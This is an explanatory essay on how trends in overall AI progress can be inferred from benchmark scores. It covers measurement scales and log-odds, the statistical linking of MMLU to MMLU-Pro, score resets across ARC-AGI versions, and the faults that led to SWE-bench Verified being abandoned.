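# Inferring overall AI progress from flagship models and changing benchmarks

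## What it takes to turn test scores into a trend

Most public evidence about the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of test scores. A developer releases a model, somebody runs it on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the result is added to a chart of earlier models' scores. Researchers, companies and governments then use the chart to estimate the rate of progress. Some safety rules depend on that rate. Three leading developers, including Google DeepMind, have thresholds for when a model speeds up AI progress itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold, which a model crosses when it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Applying such a rule requires first establishing what the trend is.

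A typical piece of evidence is a company's announcement that its new model scored highest on a test released a few months earlier. The announcement alone is not enough to determine how much faster AI is improving, because it covers one model on one test, and older models may never have been run on that test.

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The definition in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also includes the ability the test is meant to represent. In GSM8K, one of that paper's examples, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A *benchmark version* is a fixed combination of items, scoring rules and test procedure.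 Changing any of these creates a new version, even if the name stays the same.

A developer's *flagship model* is the one it presents as its best at a given time. The *frontier* is the best measured performance up to a given date. Analysts usually draw it as a running record of top models, so the line cannot fall.

The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the usual life cycle of a benchmark: scores start near the minimum, climb as models improve, and finally bunch together near the maximum, where the remaining differences could be random noise. The benchmark has then reached *saturation* and no longer separates the top models. Test makers respond with something harder, and scores drop. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, while the best model on a new test, Humanity's Last Exam, started at 13.4%.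 The score was lower because the new test was harder, not because AI had become worse, but Lee notes that it is difficult to quantify how much harder the test was.

### From a few scores to AI as a whole

Inferring general progress from such a chart takes two steps, generalizing from the models on the chart to the whole field and inferring capability from scores.

Developers decide what to release and when, and testers decide what to test, so the models on a chart are not a random sample of the field. Costa audited the public record for 62 selected systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026). Of 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 came from a single measurement programme, which supplied no results for the 35 open-weight systems (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Because Costa chose the systems, these shares do not describe the whole literature,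 but they show that a long list of data points can rest on one set of tasks and one kind of model.

The trend also depends on which scores the line is fitted to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* fits a separate line to each company's scores and mentions that fitting one to the frontier instead would capture the industry-wide rate. A company that is catching up can have a steep line while the frontier moves at its usual pace.

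Inferring capability from scores depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their test.

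Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same ability rank models more alike than tests of different abilities do. Capability tests often did not show this pattern. A reasoning test and a knowledge test could agree as closely as two reasoning tests did. The tests may fail to isolate the abilities they are named for, or models that are good at one of these abilities may usually be good at the others. Either way, first place on a "reasoning" benchmark is better evidence that a model ranks high in general than that it reasons especially well.

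People draw three kinds of claim from such evidence, and each demands more than the one before:

- a ranking claim: model A is better than model B;
- a size claim: A is better than B by this much;
- an acceleration claim: improvement is speeding up.

An acceleration claim needs at least two size claims and the dates that go with them, because it compares one step with another.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why claims about rank are much more reliable than claims about the size of a difference. A score has to be translated twice, first into what the test measures and then into what people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, as long as each translation roughly preserves order. It would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths, because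 that would require both translations to be close to exact.

Even rankings can be unreliable. Only 16% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a narrow lead may be due to chance. There may also be no single correct ranking. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that one system can beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others.

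### What a score depends on

It is tempting to treat a score as a property of a model, like its size. Costa treats it as an observation, made with a particular instrument under particular conditions. With the repeated labels left off, the equation is:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the observed score. The small letters identify the model *m*, the benchmark *b*, its version *v*, the procedure *p*, the inference budget *r*, the judge *j* and the date *t*. θ (theta) is the model's capability, which nobody can observe directly and which may consist of several abilities. The function *h* converts capability into an expected score. Each benchmark version has its own *h*, since the same model will score higher on an easy test than on a hard one. The last term, ε (epsilon), is error from sources such as chance in which questions the test contains and randomness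 in the model's answers.

The procedure covers the wording of the prompt and, when a model works through many steps with tools, the software around it. The *inference budget* is the computation, text, attempts or money that the model may use on a task. Changing this budget can greatly change the same model's score. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, allowing a second attempt raises its expected score to 51%.

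The judge, which scores the answers, can be an exact-match rule, a human grader or another language model. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different model graded them. The date belongs in the record because a system can change after its release, through new data or further training.

Costa does not estimate the terms of this equation, but the equation works as a checklist for comparisons. Suppose a new flagship scores 80% and its predecessor scored 70%. If the benchmark version, procedure, budget and judge were the same, the ten-point difference reflects a difference in capability plus error. If the new model also had more attempts, the difference reflects the larger budget as well. If the benchmark version changed, *h* changed too, and subtracting one score from the other has no clear meaning.

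Holding everything fixed still leaves a problem. Nobody knows the shape of *h*, so nobody knows how much capability ten points represent.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard vocabulary for this problem. He classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured.

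An *ordinal scale* shows only the order of the things it measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9, and any other increasing series of numbers would rank the minerals equally well.

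On an *interval scale*, one unit means the same difference everywhere. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. The zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Multiplying all values by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit, preserves comparisons between steps.

A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length, duration and temperature in kelvins are examples.

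| Claim | Example | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A is better than B | Ordinal |
| Size | The step from B to A was twice the step from C to B | Interval |
| Acceleration | Yearly steps are getting larger | Interval, with dates |
| Multiple | A is twice as capable as B | Ratio |

Perrier applies these types to AI, classifying a leaderboard as ordinal and training time and energy use as ratio scales. Percentage scores are confusing because they belong to two types at once. A score of 40% is exactly twice 20% when it counts correct answers, which makes it a ratio scale, but the same score may be only ordinal as a measure of capability. A model that scores zero on a hard test usually has some ability, and one with a perfect score may still have more to learn.

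### The same scores on two scales

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and four successive models score 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% on the same version of a test under the same conditions. The yearly gains are 20, 15 and 10 percentage points, so progress appears to be slowing.

The *odds* of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, and a score of 95% gives odds of 19. The *log-odds* is the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) for a score *s* written as a fraction.

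| Score | Gain in points | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 1.00 | 0.00 | |
| 70% | 20 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 15 | 5.67 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 10 | 19.00 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded values.) On this scale the yearly gains are growing, so the same four scores show progress speeding up rather than slowing down. The order of the models is the same on both scales.

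Each scale has its uses. If every task is a separate piece of work with the same value, percentage points measure what the user gains. If what matters is the number of failures, the final step, from 85% to 95%, is more impressive than the step from 50% to 70%, because it cuts failures by two thirds rather than two fifths. Log-odds also suit a common pattern in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped curve against time and computing power, flat near both ends. If the curve is logistic, log-odds turn it into a straight line, and some statistical estimates of hidden capability rely on this. But many other curves are also roughly S-shaped, and log-odds don't make those straight.

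Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes near the top of a test. On a test of 100 questions, two more right answers add 0.08 to the log-odds of a model at 50% and 0.53 to those of a model at 95%. Errors in the answer key can distort log-odds even more. Suppose that 4 of the 100 questions have wrong keys, so that a perfect model would score 96%. Recalculated against that maximum, the three gains in the table become 0.91, 1.05 and 2.51, and the last is more than double its original value. An apparent acceleration among nearly saturated scores is therefore especially suspect.

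Chess ratings have the same ambiguity as percentages, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If an engine gains 100 Elo points every year, its progress is linear on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of progress in computer chess is best, and that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

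The same problem occurs in real education data. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied reading scores from two surveys of American schoolchildren. On the published scale of one survey, the gap between black and white pupils grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Bond and Lang then rescaled the scores in plausible ways that kept the children in the same order. Some of these scales reversed the gap's growth in that survey and greatly reduced the growth in the other during the early school years.

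Their paper describes three ways to handle this. The cautious one is to accept only conclusions that hold on every order-preserving scale, which often leaves little of interest. The second is to assume a distribution for the hidden ability, such as a bell curve, and choose the scale that fits it. The third is to tie scores to an outcome with its own units, such as later earnings. The two bolder approaches have counterparts in AI. Capability indices assume the form of a curve, and time horizons express performance in hours of human work.

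Some defend treating ordinal scores as interval ones on pragmatic grounds. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on educational testing, quotes the classic version of this defence, which holds that the only meaningful test is whether the resulting scale is useful. Stevens partly agreed, writing that the practice often leads to fruitful results but that averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The defence is reasonable where something outside the scale can check its usefulness, such as how well the scale predicts later results. It is weaker for acceleration claims, which depend entirely on comparing the sizes of steps.

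### Joining one test to the next

The worked example used a single test for all four models. A trend over several years usually needs more than one test, because benchmarks saturate. *Linking* means using a stated statistical rule to place scores from two tests, or two versions of a test, on one scale. An *anchor* is a model or test item that appears in both and so connects them.

Links between test scores differ in strength. Moses calls the strongest kind equating. It makes scores interchangeable by adjusting for small, unintended differences in difficulty between forms of a test that the makers built in the same way. Links between different tests are weaker. They may hold only for the group of test takers whose scores produced them, or may only predict one score from the other. A new AI benchmark is usually harder on purpose and often differs in content, so it seldom meets the conditions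 for equating.

The quality of a link also depends on its anchors, the models or items common to both tests. Costa recommends choosing anchors from across the old score range, and models from several families. Flagships alone make poor anchors because, once a benchmark has saturated, the latest ones all score near its maximum, while many older models may score near zero on its successor. Relating gains on one test to gains on the other requires models that score well away from the minimum and maximum on both.

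## From MMLU to MMLU-Pro: linking an old test to its successor

For several years MMLU was the standard exam for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, appeared in 2024. Continuing a trend from MMLU to MMLU-Pro requires linking the two tests, and several models have scores on both.

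Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *MMLU-Pro* why they built a replacement for MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models still scored 86% or 87%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, gained more than ten points on a mathematics test but only about one on MMLU. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved scores by four or five points, more than the gaps between the top models. Wang and colleagues suspected that having only four options let models use shortcuts to find the right answer, that most questions tested knowledge rather than reasoning, and that mistakes in the test kept the best models from scoring higher.

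Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, counted those mistakes. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject for unclear wording, missing or multiple right answers, and wrong entries in the answer key. They found errors in more than 9% of this sample and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole test. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on those without errors.

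### What changed in the new test

To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four of them answered correctly. They added harder problems from a science and engineering website and two existing datasets. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten, and experts removed faulty questions and "wrong" options that were right. The finished test has 12,032 questions, and 83% of them have all ten options.

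The mix of subjects also changed, which affects the average score. All of MMLU-Pro's law and history questions come from MMLU, while 93% of its engineering questions are new. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight. When the weights change, a model can rise or fall relative to others without any change in its abilities.

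MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning. Chain-of-thought, a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. A model that knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the rest would score 62.5% with MMLU's four options and 55% with MMLU-Pro's ten. For a model that knows 80%, the scores would be 85% and 82%. Most of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

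### Fitting the link

A simple way to join the two tests is to fit a line to models that have taken both. The analyst first chooses the anchor models and collects their scores on each test, ideally under the same procedure. The next choice is a transformation *g*, which sets the scale for the scores: *g* may leave percentages as they are or turn them into log-odds, for example. The analyst then fits

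$$g(\text{new}) = a + b \cdot g(\text{old})$$

If *b* = 1, every model loses the same amount on the chosen scale, apart from scatter around the line, so adding back a constant continues the old series. If *b* = 1.3, gaps between models are 30% larger on the new test. A chart that only added back a constant would then show progress speeding up at the changeover even if AI were improving at the same pace as before.

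Wang and colleagues report chain-of-thought scores on both tests for five models, which are enough for a worked example.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Log-odds, MMLU | Log-odds, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | 0.51 | −0.68 |

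The best-fitting line through the log-odds has *a* = −1.14 and *b* = 0.99, so it is almost a pure shift. It predicts that a model scoring 75% on MMLU will score 48% on MMLU-Pro.

The line describes the average relationship, and individual pairs of models can depart from it. The gain from Llama-3-8B to Phi-3-medium is 0.83 in log-odds on both tests. The gain between two flagships, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, is 0.20 on MMLU and about twice that, 0.41, on MMLU-Pro.

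### Four scales, four slopes

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data could not support such a forecast without strong extra assumptions, and turned the project into an audit. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and lists releases, test results, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events, so that readers can trace which results a change affected. Costa also tested two links, one between versions of METR's time-horizon tests and one between MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Six models in the record had scores on both MMLU tests.

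Costa fitted the MMLU link on four scales. The table adds the slopes for the five models above.

| Scale | Slope, Costa's six models | Slope, five models above |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| Probit | 1.043 | 1.06 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 | 1.34 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 | 2.02 |

The probit scale resembles log-odds but uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve. The two sets of models may overlap, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

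On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a harder MMLU with the same spacing between models. In raw percentages it stretches the steps by about a third, and in logarithms it doubles them. The scores are the same each time, and a little calculus shows why the slopes have to differ. Suppose the link really is a pure shift in log-odds. If a model scores *x* on the old test and *y* on the new one, a small gain on the old test then corresponds to a gain on the new test that is larger by the factor

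$$\frac{y(1-y)}{x(1-x)}$$

in raw percentages. For Llama-3-8B the factor is 0.98, and for GPT-4o it is 1.99. A straight line through raw percentages averages over this range and comes out steeper than 1. For logarithms the factor is (1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*), which rises from 1.73 to 2.42 between the same two models. A pure shift on one scale is therefore a stretch on the others.

The choice matters most outside the range of the anchors. These are the MMLU-Pro scores that three of the five-model lines predict:

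| MMLU score | From log-odds | From raw percentages | From logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | −10% | 8% |
| 75% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 78% | 80% |

The lines nearly agree in the middle of the MMLU range. At the bottom, the raw line predicts a negative score, which is impossible. At the top, where recent flagships score, the lines differ by up to seven points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts frontier models above 90% on MMLU.

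The impossible prediction is a good reason to prefer log-odds or probit, which keep every prediction between 0 and 100%. Costa calls both natural choices for bounded scores but adds that this does not make either uniquely correct. Errors in the test can distort log-odds here too. If models lose the point on every faulty MMLU question, the maximum score is 93.5%, and the slope for the five models falls from 0.99 to 0.71. This is an extreme case, because models sometimes give the answer that a faulty key marks as correct. Gema and colleagues found that on law and formal logic, models did about as well or better on the faulty questions, perhaps because they had memorized them. But the near-perfect shift does depend on how we treat errors in the old test.

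*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses a more flexible method than a straight line. It places all models on one hidden ability scale and fits a separate rising curve for each benchmark, so scores on one benchmark can rise steeply over a range of ability where scores on another barely change. The basic version assumes that all benchmarks rank models in the same order, but an optional correction allows for exceptions.

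### How many anchors, and which ones

A slope of 0.976 is very close to 1, but six models are too few to establish that the two tests differ only by a constant shift in log-odds. The 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Even if log-odds are the right scale, the gap between two models could be about a fifth smaller or a sixth larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

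Costa also calculated the link's *statistical power*, the chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 if it does. With six models, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% to give an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models, assuming the same scatter around the line and the same spread of scores. So if yearly gains in log-odds appear 15% larger after the switch to MMLU-Pro, we can't tell from the link whether progress accelerated or the change of test caused the increase. A doubling that lasted through several generations of models would be much harder to attribute to the change of test.

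More anchors help, and so does a better choice of anchors. For this kind of regression, the standard error of the slope is

$$SE(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where σ is the typical scatter around the line, *x*ᵢ is an anchor's transformed score on the old test and *x̄* is the average of those scores. Anchors far from the average count most. Doubling their spread halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many models.

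Spreading anchors across the old test's range makes the slope less sensitive to noise. Using only GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o would give a slope of 2.03 in log-odds, against 0.99 for all five models. The two are only 0.20 apart on MMLU, a difference that noise can easily swamp, since a four-point change from rewording the prompt would move GPT-4-Turbo by about 0.35. Very weak models also make poor anchors, because blind guessing would score about 25% on MMLU.

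An anchor model also should not have been used to select the questions. Gemma-7B was one of the eight models that Wang and colleagues used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro, so the questions that remain are disproportionately ones Gemma-7B got wrong. Its low score on MMLU-Pro may partly reflect that selection.

The audit is a weak basis for any exact slope. Costa worked alone, with a hand-picked set of systems and only six models for this link. The audit uses ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact, so noise in them tends to pull the slope towards zero. Costa acknowledges this and recommends a method that allows for error on both tests. Costa also presents the MMLU comparison as a stress test of linking assumptions, not as true equating. The general warning about scales is much better supported than the figure of 0.976 because it follows from the arithmetic of the transformations.

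### Common models or common questions

School examiners often put some of last year's questions into the new paper as anchors. This year's pupils did not sit last year's paper, so examiners compare how the two groups do on the shared questions. AI testers can also use models as anchors, because a fixed model can be run on both tests without learning anything from the first.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) used models as anchors on a large scale. It split the questions of five benchmarks into blocks of at least 100 and estimated question difficulty separately in each block. More than 3,000 models had answered every question, and the paper used these common test takers to put the blocks on a single scale. This was easier than linking MMLU to MMLU-Pro, because it meant rejoining parts of existing tests.

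Common models can link the two tests only if somebody runs older models on the new test. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that this rarely happens and that developers routinely release new test versions without calibrating them against earlier ones.

Questions shared by both tests would avoid the need to rerun old models, but only if the questions stay the same. MMLU-Pro contains thousands of questions from MMLU, but most now have ten answer options, which changes their difficulty. Publicly available questions can also end up in training data, making newer models look stronger than they are. A link planned in advance would use the same set of questions in both tests and keep them secret.

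Both kinds of anchor rely on *measurement invariance*. Sühr and colleagues define this as the requirement that test takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Truong and colleagues consider this assumption especially doubtful for AI. Models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these can make a question easier for one family than for another with the same overall ability. A link fitted to one generation of models may therefore fail for the next.

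### Preparing for the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) provide experimental evidence of such a failure in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied *training on the test task*, which means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test when training a model. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data. This practice differs from training on the test's own questions, and they do not regard it as cheating.

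They tested 56 base models, which have not yet been trained further to act as chat assistants. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about seven points higher on MMLU than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The gap shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

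They also removed the multiple-choice format. The tester checks which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a lettered list. The gap on MMLU again almost disappeared. Two other tests showed no clear gap in their usual format, but showed gaps of 11 and 12 points after the researchers rewrote them as multiple choice. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice, and did not necessarily know more.

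Answering multiple-choice questions well is also an ability, but someone who reads MMLU as a measure of knowledge would mistake this gain for a gain in knowledge.

The same preparation can break a link, because it may raise scores more on one test than on another. The extra training used mostly four-option questions. It nearly closed the gap between newer and older models on MMLU, but on MMLU-Pro it reduced the gap only from 3.6 points to 2.4. A link fitted to the older models would therefore underestimate the newer models' MMLU-Pro scores by about two points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the same training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the training had taught models to choose among the letters A to D but not the letters after them.

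Their remedy is to give all models the same practice before comparing them. Linking MMLU to MMLU-Pro this way would mean first training every anchor model on both formats. Outsiders can train open-weight models, but usually not closed flagships. The largest models in the experiment had 70 billion parameters, so the effect might be larger or smaller for frontier models.

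## ARC-AGI and SWE-bench: when a new version resets the scores

Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Other replacements have pushed scores almost to zero. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize foundation, whose *Results* scoreboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (July 2026) at 92.5% on the second version and 7.78% on the third. Both scores belong to the same model, so the gap cannot be a loss of ability. But a chart that joined the two versions into one line would appear to show AI collapsing and then improving sharply, because GPT-6 scored 99.95% on the third version less than eight weeks later.

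### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles new problems, rather than how much it knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the record was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the new models that reason at length before answering, scored 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

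ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version, but its puzzles combined several rules or required steps that depend on each other. Its developers had found faults in the first version. Entries to the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. Four competitions had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles and returned about 10,000 scores, each of which could reveal a little about the puzzles.

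The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Earlier versions scored models by how many puzzles they solved. This one divides the number of actions a typical human takes on each level by the number the model takes, then squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level.

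| Version | How the makers chose items | Early top score | Top score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Written by hand; two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98% | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Tried out on about 400 people; at least two had to solve each puzzle | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | About ten people tried each game; at least two had to finish it | 0.5% (launch) | 100.0% |

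### A gain of 1 point, 2.5 points or 92 points

Several models have scores on more than one version.

| Model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

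From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, the score rose by 1 point on the first version, 2.5 on the second and 92 on the third. Scores on the first two were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. The third was in the range where scores rise most for a given improvement in the model. We can't tell from these figures whether the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 was larger than earlier steps between OpenAI's models.

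Squaring makes the score climb even more steeply. Suppose each of four successive models halves the number of actions its predecessor needed, so that they need 8, 4, 2 and 1 times as many as the human on every level. The first scores 0%, because the tester stops a model that exceeds five times the human number, and the others score 6%, 25% and 100%. The score rises by larger and larger amounts even though each model improves on the last by the same factor.

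*momom2's shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic, objects that this metric guarantees high human scores, penalises anything below human level and is close to a yes-or-no measure. The designers argue that without squaring, a model that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half the score, which would blur the difference between near-human and clearly worse play. Later results partly support the criticism. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation had expected models to solve games but to need more exploration than people. Instead, once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. A test like this can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved when models pass a threshold that many of its games share.

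The test procedure also changed while scores were rising. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. If Opus 5 ran on the standard software, as seems likely, scores with that software rose from 30% in July to 63% in September.

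Even the name "ARC-AGI-3" covers more than one version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the human baseline would move from the second-best player to the median player on each level, and that models could now earn extra credit on a level for beating that baseline. The foundation estimated the effect at about half a percentage point, which is as much as the best model's entire score. ARC Prize also revised at least 15 of the games.

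### Choosing questions that current models fail

ARC's makers wanted puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI, but they screened them mainly on people. Other test makers screen directly on models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested every question proposed for *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. A low starting score on such a test is part of the design, so it doesn't show how weak the models are.

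Suppose a benchmark's makers start with 1,000 candidate questions. Models A and B, from different developers, each answer 700 correctly, though not the same 700. The makers filter out every question that A got right, which leaves 300. B can answer 120 of those. A's developer then releases model C, which can answer everything A could and another 100 questions.

| Model | All 1,000 candidates | The 300 that remain |
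|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 33% |

A and B score the same on the full pool but 40 points apart on the new test. C scores higher than B on the full pool but lower on the new test, because it shares most of A's weaknesses. C's lead over A is 10 points on the full pool and 33 on the new test.

Part of the later rise in scores can happen without any improvement in the model. Suppose that A always gets 600 of the candidates right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. The filter keeps the 200 that A always gets wrong and about 100 of the last group that it happened to miss. On a second run, the same model will answer about 50 of those 100 correctly and score about 17%.

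Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect in real data. They used 18 language models in turn to filter out the easy questions from four tests, then compared all 18 on what remained. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The model used as the filter almost always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and the order of the other models depended on which filter was used. These models were small by today's standards, but the mechanism does not depend on size. Filtering with several models at once, as Phan and colleagues did, should spread the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it for the group as a whole.

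A difficulty filter also goes out of date quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose its questions using the results of seven open-weight models, fixed in August 2026. By the time the paper appeared in October, the leading models had already surpassed the chosen range of difficulty.

The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that when a puzzle qualifies if at least two people solve it, some puzzles will qualify by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26%. So "100% solvable by humans" does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A model can therefore overtake the average person long before it reaches the maximum score.

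Filtering can also increase the share of faulty questions. A question that a good model gets wrong may be hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates in the example had wrong keys and A missed all of them, filtering would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to 17%.

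### SWE-bench: replaced because it was faulty

Each task in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model cannot see. Some of those tests check that the reported problem is fixed, and the others check that the rest of the program still works. Margondai and colleagues cite a gain of 67.3 percentage points in one year, but they also cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated success rates severalfold.

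OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The review was meant to remove unfair tasks, not to make the test harder. For the next year and a half, developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave it up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins from a slowdown: in six months the best score had moved only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The company audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the test, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

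- 35.5% had tests that demanded one particular way of writing the solution;
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description never mentioned;
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task, for example, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function any other name.

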